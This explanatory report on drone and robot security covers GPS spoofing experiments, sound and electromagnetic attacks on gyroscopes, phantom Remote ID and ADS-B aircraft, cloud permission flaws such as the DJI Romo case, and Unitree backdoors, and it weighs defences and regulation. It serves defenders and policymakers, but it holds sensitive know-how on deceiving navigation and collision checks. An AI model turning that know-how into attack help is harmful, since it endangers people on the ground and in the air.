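On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to take over a helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, about 1.5 metres long and weighing 4.5 kilograms, of a kind that police used. The drone cost $80,000, and its navigation system combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors.

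The team put its transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres from the helicopter, which was hovering 15 to 18 metres above the ground. The false signals at first matched the real ones to within a few metres, then overpowered them. The team next made the GPS data show the helicopter climbing. The autopilot responded by diving, and a safety pilot took over when the helicopter was about 3 metres above the ground.

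A second sensor protects a drone from false signals only if the software gives it enough weight. The helicopter's estimator took direct height measurements only from an altimeter, which the false signals could not affect. But it also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and that was enough to cause the dive.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) set out the theory of capturing a drone with false GPS signals in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured when the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of its position and speed. They distinguish overt attackers, who make no effort to hide, from covert ones, who try to avoid setting off the drone's checks. In their field test, capture led to navigation errors from which the aircraft could not recover.

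Taking over a drone's estimate of its position is much easier than steering the drone. Steering requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and to anticipate how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues demonstrated control in three dimensions for short periods. They thought precise control would be hard but causing a crash would not be.

The test conditions also favoured the attackers. The team owned the target helicopter, which was hovering in a known place. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) reports that the helicopter's mode for flying without GPS was off. Shepard and colleagues say they flew it in its standard configuration, so the mode may have been off when the helicopter was delivered. Turning it on might not have helped, because the false GPS data would first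 have to be detected.

At the House hearing, AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, noted that the software had taken the team four years to develop and argued that spoofing would be much harder in real conditions. This was a fair objection to the idea that anyone could steer a police drone across a city. It was less reassuring about crashes, because Shepard and colleagues thought an ordinary GPS signal simulator could already confuse a commercial drone. Cheap software-defined radios have since made the equipment easier to obtain.

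### Newer attacks and real interference

Several newer experiments examine how false signals can avoid detection. Zeng and colleagues describe a test in which a false signal moved a vehicle's computed position by 157 metres in 100 seconds. This average drift of about 1.6 metres per second was three times the rate in the example above. The researchers shaped the signal to fit the way the estimator combined satellite and inertial data. Another attack turned a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees over about 11 minutes without setting off an alarm. A drone that flies a kilometre with that heading error ends up about 20 metres to one side.

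Groups of drones are also vulnerable. In one experiment in the survey, researchers tailored false signals to the positions of two drones and made them collide at a chosen point. Another method shifts a whole formation towards a false destination without changing the apparent distances between the drones, so drones that check their positions only against one another would not detect the attack.

These results show that outlier tests can fail against an attacker who knows how they work. The researchers usually chose the target and knew a good deal about its estimator, so the results do not establish how often an attack would succeed against an unfamiliar drone in wind, among buildings, with a pilot watching.

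Real interference is common in some places. Civil aviation reported more than 1,600 cases around the Baltic in the first half of 2024, which Zeng and colleagues link to electronic warfare. The figure covers crewed aircraft and is over two years old, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a drone. An airliner at cruising height can pick up interference from a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away, while hills and buildings may shield a drone flying at 50 metres.

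Interference with a civilian drone may be more likely to come from someone protecting a site against drones. Zeng and colleagues say that commercial drones commonly encounter jamming and rebroadcast-signal spoofing meant to clear them from controlled airspace. A police drone sent to a stadium could lose track of its position because another agency is trying to stop a different drone.

The cause of an accident is often hard to establish. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha and colleagues say the South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference with GPS was to blame. They attribute Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 drone in 2011 to jamming and spoofing. Shepard and colleagues call Iran's account of the capture "highly questionable" because the drone should have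 been using encrypted military signals. They add that spoofing might have worked if Iran jammed those signals and the drone fell back on civil ones.

A ground robot can usually stop when its position looks doubtful, and it can check that position by counting the turns of its wheels. Boats are more exposed. Humphreys told the House hearing that false signals could probably make many marine autopilots veer gradually off course, which would be especially dangerous in a narrow channel.

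### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Attackers can also disturb sensors that do not use radio signals. A drone's gyroscope is typically a tiny vibrating structure on a chip. When the drone turns, the structure moves sideways as it vibrates, and the chip calculates the rate of rotation from this movement. Sound at the right pitch can also move the structure this way, so the chip registers a rotation that isn't happening. The autopilot tries to correct this false rotation within milliseconds, and the drone may lose its balance.

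South Korean researchers reported at the 2015 USENIX Security conference that they had brought down a drone by using sound to disrupt its gyroscope. The speaker was mounted on the drone, and only some of the gyroscope models they tested were vulnerable. Sound weakens quickly with distance, so an attacker on the ground would need a much more powerful and well-aimed source. Manufacturers can choose a less sensitive gyroscope or enclose it in damping material, though an enclosure adds weight and may trap heat.

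At the 2023 NDSS security symposium, another South Korean team reported an attack on the wiring between the inertial sensors and the autopilot's processor. The sensors send their readings as electrical pulses. Strong electromagnetic interference can add voltages to the wires and change the readings after the sensor has measured correctly, so fitting a different gyroscope may not help. Distance is again the main practical limit. The field weakens as it spreads, so the attacker has to be close or use a lot of power.

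Shielding the wires reduces the interference but adds weight and cost. The sensor could also send a checksum with each reading so the processor can discard corrupted ones. That would stop corrupted readings from affecting the motors, but a multirotor drone with no gyroscope readings will still fall within moments.

PX4 can run several estimators at once, each with a different combination of inertial sensors and magnetometers, and use the one whose data are most consistent. This helps if one sensor fails, but it helps less if the same sound or field disturbs two identical chips on one board. Each extra estimator also uses more memory and processing power.

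### Defences and their costs

Signal authentication addresses forgery most directly. Galileo, the European satellite system, provides it on a free civil signal. A satellite sends its navigation data with a short code computed from a secret key, then sends the key a little later. The receiver stores the code and uses the key to check it when the key arrives. A forger can't compute the right code in time because the key is still secret.

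Galileo's authentication works only if the receiver supports it, has a roughly correct clock and waits for the result. It does not protect against jamming, and it authenticates the data in the signal but not the signal's travel time. An attacker who rebroadcasts the real signal with a delay can therefore change the computed position without altering the data. A drone that also receives unauthenticated satellite signals can ignore them and lose some accuracy, or use them and remain partly exposed.

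A receiver with several antennas can work out which direction signals come from. This helps it detect false signals, because those from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. An array of antennas can also reduce reception in the direction of a jammer. The military fits arrays to large drones such as the Gray Eagle, but Sharifi and colleagues consider the extra antennas and electronics too heavy and power-hungry for many small drones. A metal shield under a single antenna is lighter and blocks some signals from the ground, but it also blocks signals from satellites near the horizon and works less well when the drone tilts.

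Some checks need little or no new hardware. A receiver can measure total radio power and trigger an alarm when it rises suddenly. This detects crude attacks but may miss false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. The receiver can also check for distortion where the false and real codes overlap, but Shepard and colleagues warn that reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, particularly when the receiver is moving. In a city, a sensitive alarm could therefore go off repeatedly when there is no attack.

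Visual navigation gives a drone a position estimate that false radio signals cannot change. A downward-facing camera can measure movement over the ground, and software can match the images to a map. This needs processing power, adequate light and a surface with enough detail, so it may fail over water, fresh snow or a smoky fire. Errors in the measured movement also accumulate unless the software recognises known places. Zeng and colleagues conclude that visual and inertial methods work for short periods, but only satellite navigation gives a precise absolute position over long periods. An attacker could also alter the scene to deceive a learned vision model.

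Changing how the estimator handles disagreement costs almost nothing if the drone already has suitable sensors. PX4 has a mode for places where satellite signals may disappear permanently, in which it resets to the satellite position only when it has no other source of position or speed. However, if its own estimate has drifted far enough, PX4 will mark a genuine satellite signal as faulty when the signal returns.

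These settings don't help if the false signal is already present when the drone starts up, because PX4 has no earlier position to compare it with. The pilot has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map, switch off satellite navigation and enter the correct position. Someone standing next to the drone can do this easily. A remote operator launching from a dock could have the software compare the satellite position with the dock's known location before takeoff. This check takes little effort and would catch a large error.

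In 2012 Humphreys recommended that the US require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms). The helicopter his team took over weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have covered it. A weight limit makes some sense, because a heavier drone can do more damage when it falls and more easily carry extra equipment. But an 18-pound limit would exclude many of the drones that police and inspectors use.

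### Filing a defect against the wrong pole

A false position can cause harm even when the drone lands safely. Suppose a utility company's drone is photographing a row of wooden poles 60 metres apart, and its position is wrong by that distance. It is sent to pole 18 but arrives at pole 17, where it photographs a cracked insulator. The company's software files the picture by its coordinates, so the defect is recorded under pole 18.

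A repair crew climbs pole 18, finds nothing wrong and may close the report as a false alarm. The record for pole 17 contains a photograph of pole 16, which is in good condition. The cracked insulator may stay in place until it fails or until the next inspection.

More precise satellite positioning would not protect a drone from spoofing. Many survey drones use corrections from a base station to reduce normal errors to a few centimetres. Humphreys told the U.S. House of Representatives that such corrections on ships were not a defence against spoofing, and the same applies to drones. Even with these corrections, a spoofed drone could report the wrong pole's coordinates.

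The company can check which pole a picture shows without relying on the coordinates. The drone could photograph the number plate on each pole, or software could compare the new picture with an earlier one of the same pole. If photographing the plate adds 10 seconds per pole, a survey of 10,000 poles needs about 28 more hours of flying. It would cost less to require a crew that finds no defect to compare the pole with the photograph, and check the neighbouring poles, before closing the report.

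Deliberate spoofing probably causes such a mix-up less often than ordinary interference or an error in the company's own map. Checking the pole's identity catches the mix-up in all three cases, so a utility can justify the cost even if it doesn't expect an attack.

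## False identity and traffic data in shared airspace

A drone that knows its exact position can still hit another aircraft. A pilot standing nearby can hear a helicopter coming and land the drone, but nobody can do this when the drone is flying beyond visual line of sight. As Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, many small drones also carry no sensor that reliably detects other aircraft. The drone and its remote operator therefore depend on what other aircraft report about themselves.

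### Three sources of traffic data

Remote ID rules in the United States and the European Union require most drones to broadcast their identity, position and speed, along with the position of the ground control station or operator. Under the usual technical standard, drones do this at least once a second over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The main purpose is to let police and the public identify a drone, but other drones could also use the broadcasts to avoid collisions. A drone that isn't broadcasting may still be legal, since Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) note in *TBRD* that US pilots may fly without Remote ID at sites the FAA has recognised for the purpose.

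Crewed aircraft use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) for a similar purpose, broadcasting their satellite-derived positions to air traffic control and to one another. A drone can carry a receiver for these reports. According to Sharifi and colleagues, regulators generally discourage or prohibit small drones from transmitting ADS-B because the extra transmitters would crowd the frequency.

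Traffic management services work over the internet. Drone operators send their planned routes to a service supplier, which exchanges them with other suppliers and checks for conflicts. The services can also pass on Remote ID reports, weather and maps of obstacles.

| | Remote ID | ADS-B | Traffic management service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends | The drone | Mostly crewed aircraft | Drone operators and data companies |
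| Who checks | Usually nobody on receipt, though police can look up the identity later | Air traffic control, where it has radar coverage | The supplier, which checks accounts and compares plans |
| Effect of a false message | A phantom drone, or a real one shown in the wrong place | A phantom aircraft that drones avoid | A route that looks full when it is empty, or the reverse |
| Effect of a missing message | Police cannot identify the drone, and other drones may not avoid it | A drone may not know that an aircraft is close | Other operators plan as if the flight did not exist |

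Neither broadcast normally carries authentication. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) note in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* that free software can already broadcast any Remote ID position from cheap hardware. Veara and colleagues explain that the broadcasts are open because authentication adds complexity and can stop equipment from different makers working together, and because a collision warning is most useful when every receiver can read it immediately.

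A genuine report can also give the wrong position, because a drone that calculates its location from false satellite signals will broadcast that error.

### A helicopter that is not there

Suppose a fire department sends a drone to an overturned tanker 3 kilometres away. At 15 metres per second, the trip should take 200 seconds. Someone near the route broadcasts false ADS-B messages describing a helicopter at the drone's height, 1,500 metres ahead and approaching at 35 metres per second.

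The messages have the right format, so the drone's receiver accepts them. The avoidance software divides the distance by the closing speed of 50 metres per second and calculates that a collision is 30 seconds away. If it is set to act at 40 seconds or less, it diverts the drone at once.

If the drone stops and waits for two minutes, the trip takes 320 seconds instead of 200. If it descends, it comes closer to trees and power lines. If it turns, it could enter the path of a real aircraft that does not broadcast. An attacker who keeps the phantom circling over the tanker might keep the drone away until it has to return because its battery is low.

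The remote operator may be unable to help, because the helicopter on the operator's map comes from the same messages. An attacker can also falsify the map alone. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) distinguishes phantoms sent to the aircraft from phantoms sent to its command centre. In the second case, a cautious operator might recall a drone that had detected nothing. Fabricated aircraft can also clutter a display enough to hide a real conflict, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026).

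False Remote ID messages can mislead police too. Veara and colleagues describe an attacker who records a law-abiding pilot's broadcasts and replays them beside a stadium during a flight ban, so that the pilot appears to be breaking it. A smuggler flying a drone to a prison could copy a legitimate drone's identity and appear compliant long enough to drop the contraband.

### Simulated drones

Veara and colleagues tested phantoms on four simulated drones. Each started at one corner of a 40-metre square and flew to the opposite corner, using the others' Remote ID positions to avoid collisions. The researchers then placed five phantom drones in a line across the square. The original four all changed course, but none collided and all reached their destinations. The attacker knew the route in advance, and the messages travelled over a computer network instead of a radio link.

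Webb and colleagues simulated a more dangerous deception, in which a real drone broadcasts a false position. In the simulation, between 4 and 16 delivery drones crossed a square kilometre of city while the deceptive drone flew straight through without avoiding them. The researchers ran each setting 30 times and counted every approach within 50 metres.

With 16 delivery drones that accepted all broadcasts as true, the drone broadcasting a false position came within 50 metres of another drone an average of 2.2 times per run. That average fell to 0.23 when the drones shared signal-strength measurements to estimate its true position and avoided that area. But in airspace this crowded, most close approaches were between drones reporting their true positions. These averaged 6.8 per run under either method, so the total fell only from 9.0 to 7.0.

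The method also needs many nearby drones. The typical error in the estimated position of the drone sending false data was 64 metres with 16 drones, but 334 metres with four, the minimum for the calculation. An error of 334 metres is too large to be much use for avoidance. The simulation also made the task easier by leaving out lost messages and reflections from buildings. After five seconds, it identified the drone sending false data to the software, so the results show how well drones can avoid a known source of false data but give little indication of how quickly they would find one.

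### False aircraft in the cockpit

Researchers have studied phantoms more thoroughly in crewed aviation. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Like the drone in the example, it works in time instead of distance. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the horizontal calculation, where *r* is the distance in nautical miles and *v* the closing speed in knots:

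time to closest approach = (*r* − 3²/*r*) / *v*

Dividing 5 nautical miles by 300 knots gives 60 seconds, but the formula gives 38 seconds because it includes a safety margin based on 3 nautical miles.

Smith and colleagues fed 6,000 real flight paths from six airports into the standard code for ACAS X, a newer version of the collision avoidance system, and simulated an attacker on the ground creating a false aircraft. The false aircraft triggered an alert in 44% of runs, and in 79% when the target was at low altitude. On average, the attacks moved the target 590 feet (180 metres) from its original height, but the attacker could not steer it at will.

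These figures do not apply directly to drones. An airliner's system queries a nearby aircraft and waits for a reply, so an attacker has to send a convincing one, using a powerful transmitter and an antenna that follows the target. A drone that only receives ADS-B signals sends no query, so it is probably easier to deceive.

False alerts can also do harm after they stop. Smith and colleagues cite a simulator study with 30 pilots in which attacks on safety systems led to abandoned landings and diversions. Crews who thought their collision avoidance system was faulty were likely to reduce its sensitivity or put it on standby, which left them less protected against real aircraft. A drone operator who had seen several phantom aircraft in a week might well do the same.

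On 1 March 2025, ten crewed aircraft near Washington National Airport received false collision alerts over three hours, and three abandoned their landings. Conference Intel's *Unknown Target* (2026) summarises a talk by Giacomo Longo, who analysed public flight data and concluded that this may have been the first real attack on the system. The alerts show that phantom aircraft can disrupt real flights, but they alone do not show that anyone meant harm, since test or counter-drone equipment might also produce false signals. All the drone results above come from simulation.

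### Misleading a service without breaking into it

An attacker can make a traffic management service give misleading results without breaking into it. Suppose a service allows ten flights an hour along a corridor, and someone with valid accounts books eight that never take off. Other operators see that the corridor is nearly fully booked, and a utility company's inspection flight has to wait. Stronger passwords would not help, because the attacker did not use a stolen password. The service supplier would have to compare bookings with actual flights and limit bookings by operators who repeatedly fail to use them.

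Sharifi and colleagues warn that false or outdated wind, terrain or traffic data can also pass straight into a drone's route planning. Many programs treat any encrypted web connection as secure, but encryption does not make the data true, and drones have no standard way to verify it.

Sharifi and colleagues recommend signing and timestamping data, comparing data across providers, and using a cautious fallback, such as returning to base, when the data fail a check. Comparison helps only if the providers are independent, because two weather services that buy the same feed will give matching data even when the feed is wrong.

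There is less evidence on drone traffic services than on broadcasts. Sharifi and colleagues draw on attacks seen in connected aviation and road vehicles, which make the danger plausible but don't show how often an attack on a drone traffic service would succeed.

### Identity in public, operator in private

Anyone with a suitable receiver can use Remote ID to find the person flying a drone. It helps police find someone flying over a crowd, but it is equally useful to an armed suspect looking for the officer flying a drone over his house, or to an angry landowner looking for a utility crew.

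US rules allow a drone to broadcast a temporary session number instead of its serial number, which makes it harder to follow one aircraft from day to day. The session number does not hide the operator's position. Sharifi and colleagues describe a research protocol called SNELL that encrypts the operator's location so that only approved recipients can read it. Under other proposals, drones would broadcast slightly altered coordinates, but these would be less useful for avoiding collisions.

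If operators' locations are encrypted, someone must decide who gets a key. If thousands of police departments have one, a single careless department could expose every operator's location. If only a few do, an officer at the scene may have to telephone for the information. Encryption also would not hide a pilot from someone who receives the drone's first broadcast, because most hand-flown drones take off within a few metres of the pilot. Sharifi and colleagues find that existing privacy methods still allow tracking from the flight data, and regulators have not adopted a standard method.

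Stored records are another risk. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a 2022 data breach at the Chinese drone maker DJI exposed more than 80,000 drone IDs.

### What it costs to check a report

Signing each broadcast would stop strangers from forging messages in someone else's name. Veara and colleagues tested signing on a small processor of a type common in add-on Remote ID modules. A digital signature took 1.2 seconds to compute, too slow for one message a second, and added 139 bytes. Their alternative, which uses the same delayed-key method as Galileo's satellite signals, took 10 milliseconds and added 68 bytes.

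The comparison probably makes ordinary signatures look worse than they are, because the researchers chose an unusually large 512-bit key to match the strength of their own method. A common 256-bit key would be faster and produce a signature of about 64 bytes. Energy is not a serious obstacle either, since even the slow signature used only about a quarter of a joule, far less than a small drone's motors use every second.

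The delayed-key method has a different drawback, which is that each key arrives a second after its message. Two drones flying towards each other at 15 metres per second each close 30 metres in that time. The receiver also has to check with a traffic service that the key belongs to a registered flight. When Veara and colleagues added this check to their simulation, the four drones ignored ten phantoms. A drone without an internet connection would need the list of registered flights in advance.

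Dickerson and colleagues point out, however, that a drone with a valid key can still sign a false position. They studied whether ground receivers could detect this from the strength of the signal. In their model, doubling the distance cuts the received power by about 7 decibels, while random variation has a standard deviation of 3.4 decibels. Several receivers can therefore test whether the pattern of signal strengths fits the claimed position.

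In one simulation, six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres monitored a passing drone for 20 seconds. When the drone's claimed position was wrong by 200 metres, the test detected the error 67% of the time, with one false alarm per 1,000 checks. At one check every 20 seconds, each drone in view would trigger a false alarm about every five and a half hours.

A false position report is not always easier to detect when it is further from the drone's true position. If the reported position is very far away, all six receivers are at almost the same distance from it. The drone's transmitting power and the rate at which its signal fades are unknown, and the test can fit values for both that account for most of the mismatch between the measured signal and the reported position. In the worst direction, no test of this kind could reach 90% detection, however large the position error. If the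 transmitting power were known, the receivers would provide nine times as much evidence in that case.

A simpler plausibility test would catch the most extreme claims. Bluetooth does not carry 50 kilometres, so a receiver can reject a Bluetooth message from a drone that claims to be that far away. Software can also reject aircraft that jump between positions or fly impossibly fast. A small drone can run these tests with almost no extra resources, but a careful forger can pass them.

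Signal-strength checks place little burden on the drone because most of the equipment is on the ground. Six receivers might be enough for a refinery or stadium, but a 100-kilometre power line would need many more. Drones can check one another instead, though *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) notes that this works only if enough drones sending truthful data are nearby.

Radar and cameras rely less on what other aircraft transmit, because they can detect an aircraft that sends nothing. Onboard radar adds weight and drains the battery. A camera is lighter but works poorly in fog, darkness or smoke. Ground radar adds no weight to the drone, but someone must pay for it, and hills and buildings block its view.

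Even a drone with a good camera cannot safely ignore an aircraft reported by broadcast just because the camera does not detect it. Suppose 1% of reported aircraft are phantoms and the camera detects 90% of real ones. Out of 1,000 reported aircraft, 990 are real, and the camera misses 99 of those. It also detects nothing for the 10 phantoms, so 99 of the 109 aircraft it does not detect, or 91%, are real. The drone should therefore normally give way and let the operator investigate afterwards, so a convincing phantom will usually delay it.

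### Who has to give way

The FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flight beyond visual line of sight, still under review in early December 2026, would use these position reports to determine right of way. Drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Many crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The exceptions are aircraft using airports or heliports, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or flying over the most densely populated areas.

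According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, drones would only have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position when flying in Class B and C airspace or over the most populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone that received no ADS-B signal could continue as if no aircraft were nearby. The pilot of an old aircraft without a transmitter would have to spot the drone, which may be less than a metre across. If an aircraft's transmitter failed in flight, its pilot might become responsible for giving way to drones without knowing it.

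Some drone manufacturers think that even the limited duty to detect aircraft that don't transmit is technically unrealistic, and want more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Private pilots' organisations reply that many older aircraft cannot reasonably be fitted with them, and that drone operators should be responsible for avoiding other aircraft. AirData, a drone software company, reports that more than half of the nearly 3,100 public comments on the FAA's proposal concerned right of way. The FAA reopened comments on right of way and electronic visibility for two weeks in early 2026.

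CSIS objects to using population density to decide which drones must detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Density helps estimate how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor measure of how many aircraft are nearby. Crop-spraying planes, for example, fly low over nearly empty land. CSIS would instead require independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting a non-broadcasting aircraft, and would encourage more aircraft to carry transmitters.

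That arrangement is probably safer, though it would raise the cost of rural inspection flights, which are among the most useful. It would mainly protect against missing reports. More transmitters would not stop forged ones, and a duty to yield to every broadcasting aircraft would give a fake helicopter the same priority as a real one.

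## Docks, cloud services and the operator's own network

A docked drone gets its orders through a chain of computers on the ground, many of which belong to outside companies rather than the agency flying it. An intruder with access to the right computer in that chain can send the drone orders without forging a radio signal, because the system will sign and deliver them as if they came from the operator.

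### One emergency call

Suppose a caller reports a chemical smell at a warehouse. A call-taker types the address into the dispatch software, which passes it to the drone vendor's cloud service. A remote operator at police headquarters sees the call on a map and clicks to launch the drone. The cloud service checks the operator's account and sends the order to a dock on a fire station roof. The dock opens and the drone takes off, then receives orders from the cloud service and sends back video over a mobile network. Firefighters on their way watch the video to see whether anyone has collapsed outside. When the drone lands, the dock uploads the recording to the police evidence store.

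Programmes differ in the details, but Sheh and colleagues describe a similar chain.

| Step | Trusted account or key | Responsible party | Effect of an outage | Effect of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | Key that lets it send locations to the drone service | Dispatch centre and its software supplier | Operator has to type in the address | Drone goes to the wrong place, or callers' details leak |
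| Launch order | Operator's login | Police or fire department | Nobody can launch remotely | Intruder can launch, divert or recall drones |
| Dock | Key that identifies the dock to the cloud service | Agency for the site and power, vendor for the software | Drone stays inside, or has to land elsewhere | Intruder can keep the dock shut or use it to enter the building's network |
| Mobile network | SIM card | Carrier | Drone loses its link and follows its preset response | Intruder can block traffic, and can alter it if nothing else protects it |
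| Vendor's cloud | Vendor's staff accounts and the keys that authorise orders | Vendor and its hosting company | Many agencies may lose remote launch at once | Intruder may reach many agencies' drones |
| Live video | Viewers' logins and shared links | Agency and vendor | Crews arrive without a picture | Strangers can watch the scene and see where officers are |
| Evidence store | Account that uploads recordings | Agency and storage company | Recordings wait on the drone or dock | Intruder can leak, alter or delete evidence |

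Even without an attacker, a system that depends on more parts has more ways to fail. Firefighters get a picture from the drone only if the operator's login, the cloud service, the dock, the mobile network and the drone all work. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). That is about 44 hours of failure a year, compared with 9 for any one part. But a storm can knock out the dock and the mobile masts together. Overlapping failures reduce the yearly total, but those caused by a storm would come when the agency most needs the drone.

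It can also be hard to tell who should fix a fault. Sheh and colleagues point out that each connected system adds more responsible parties, because providers outsource some of their functions to others. If the video freezes over the warehouse, the carrier, the vendor and the vendor's hosting company may each see only their own part of the problem.

### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides what that person may do. When a hotel's front desk checks a guest's passport, it authenticates the guest, whose key card should then open only one room. If every card opened every room, guests could enter each other's rooms even though the front desk had checked every passport correctly.

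Whenever an operator requests something from a drone, such as video, the cloud service has to check that the login is valid and that the operator may use that drone. If the programmers leave out the second check, any customer with a valid login can reach every customer's drones without stealing a password.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, found an error of this kind in early 2026 in the cloud service for the Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner made by the drone company DJI. He wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller, so he wrote a program that connected to DJI's servers with his robot's credentials. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the servers gave him access to about 7,000 robots in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones and floor plans of people's homes. In nine minutes his program collected over 100,000 messages.

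The robots communicated through a broker, a server that sorts messages into channels and passes them to subscribers. The broker checked that a subscriber had a valid login but not whether the subscriber owned the robot, so anyone with a valid login could read every channel. The connections had always been encrypted, as DJI said, but the encryption protected messages only between each device and the server, and the server was sending them to the wrong person.

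DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls this a "backend validation issue" that the company found in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. It released automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, but the first did not reach all its servers. DroneXL reports that thousands of robots were still visible shortly after a DJI spokesperson described the problem as fixed. A separate flaw let owners view their own robot's camera without its PIN. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed the PIN flaw by late February, paid Azdoufal $30,000 for one discovery and promised a wider upgrade within a month.

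These reports concern a robot vacuum and don't show that DJI's drone services had the same error. DroneXL notes that outside audits of DJI's drones had found no unexpected data transmission, but this error was on a server. The Romo also held three security certifications, so certification is weak evidence that a vendor's servers check permissions correctly. An agency could ask for a more direct test, in which the vendor sets up two customer accounts with one drone each and confirms that neither customer can see or fly the other's drone. The vendor should repeat the test whenever it changes its servers, since they can change without any update to the drones.

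In 2017 the security researcher Kevin Finisterre found that developers at the drone maker DJI had left keys to the company's cloud storage in public code. The storage held customers' flight logs and identity documents, and some of the logs appeared to come from government and military users. In 2018 the security company Check Point reported a flaw that exposed DJI users' accounts. A DJI vice president called the flaw "potentially critical" (Vanian, 2018).

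### From the robot into the network

An uncrewed vehicle can also give an intruder a way into its owner's network. In March 2025 Finisterre and another researcher, Andreas Makris, disclosed an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The service started with the robot and opened a tunnel over the internet that could pass through the owner's firewall. The vulnerability report, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), explains that anyone with a valid management key could take complete control of the robot. The intruder could then reach everything on the local network that the robot could.

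The service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected to it, only two of which were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The researchers also found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Makris told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had intended to build a surveillance tool or had just programmed carelessly.

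Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the tunnel service, which an outside company provided. Unitree changed the key on 24 March and shut the service down on 29 March, according to GMT8 Press, and said its newer models were unaffected. AHA! gave the flaw a provisional severity score of 6.1 out of 10, which is fairly low for complete remote control, because an attacker first needed the key. The score seems reasonable for one robot, but it does not account for one key giving access to the whole fleet, or for what an intruder might do on the owner's network afterwards.

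In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw, in the Bluetooth connection that owners of four newer Unitree models use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the robots' software, so someone nearby who knew the keys could take over a robot completely. The researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range, although the attack they published only restarted a robot. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

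Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing one of the affected models. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force and got no answer. A robotics security specialist told IEEE Spectrum that, until a fix arrives, owners can turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network.

Controllers and docks can provide a similar route. A tablet that connects to a drone in the field may later join the station's Wi-Fi, and a dock may share a network with office computers. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk on infecting one drone and using its existing connections to compromise other drones or their control station.

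### From an email to the drone

An intruder can also reach the drone through the operator's office accounts. For example, a records clerk might follow a link in an email to a fake login page and type in her password. Her account probably can't fly a drone, but the intruder can use her mailbox to send a convincing message to the drone team's supervisor, whose account can. If the supervisor falls for the same trick, the intruder can open the drone console from another country.

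The first password an attacker obtains may belong to someone outside the agency. Sheh and colleagues note that several well-known intrusions into large companies began at a contractor or supplier with access to the target. For a drone programme, that contractor might be the company that maintains the docks.

None of the cases above is an intrusion into a police, fire or utility network through a drone. The closest are the leaks of government flight logs in 2017 and of the San Francisco police footage that EFF described. There is too little public evidence to estimate how often such intrusions happen. An agency may prefer not to publicise an intrusion, and it may never notice one if it keeps no logs from its docks.

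### Devices the IT department cannot manage

An IT department usually manages a laptop by installing a program that reports what software the laptop runs, applies updates and looks for signs of an intruder. The specialised computers in a drone often can't run such a program, and Sheh and colleagues add that owners often can't replace or upgrade these computers. A drone on a mobile network is even harder to monitor, because its traffic may bypass the office firewall, where the IT department would look for anything unusual.

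Some organisations ban every device that the IT department can't manage. A police chief who wants a drone programme may get one anyway, through an informal exception or a separate internet contract. Sheh and colleagues warn that the organisation may then ignore the new entry points this creates for attackers. Because the dock is officially banned, nobody adds it to the equipment list, reads its logs or changes its default password.

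They recommend changing the policy to admit the devices deliberately and managing the risk in other ways. One way is to monitor the dock's connections with a firewall outside it. A dock needs to contact its vendor's servers and perhaps a few other services, so the firewall can allow those connections, block the rest and raise an alarm if the dock tries to reach, for example, the payroll system. Someone has to keep the list of permitted addresses up to date, because if the vendor moves a server, an outdated list could leave the drone unable to leave its dock.

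### Cheaper intrusions

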